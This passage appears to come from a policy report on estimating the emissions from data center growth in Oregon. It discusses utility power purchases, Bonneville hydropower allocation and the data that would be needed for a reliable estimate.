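The first and last rows differ by 3 million tons a year, more than twice the published estimate for all 56 sites. None of the rows is a forecast, because emissions depend on which utility serves each new site and what electricity that utility buys.

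Oregon's emissions limits lower the estimated emissions for Portland General Electric, but not for the cooperatives that serve many of eastern Oregon's data center campuses. Even if Portland General Electric meets the limits, regional emissions may fall by less than the utility's own. If it buys power from existing dams or wind farms, their previous customers may switch to gas-fired power.

The average method can also be misleading for eastern Oregon, because it assigns a large share of hydropower to data centers in the Bonneville Power Administration's region. These data centers don't qualify for Bonneville's cheapest power, so their utilities may have to buy much of their supply on the market, where the mix of sources is different and often unknown.

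Oregon doesn't yet have the information to estimate reliably how much data center growth adds to emissions. Data on installed capacity are missing, and the estimate would also require each site's hourly electricity use, its utility's purchases in those hours and a forecast of which power plants the region will build.
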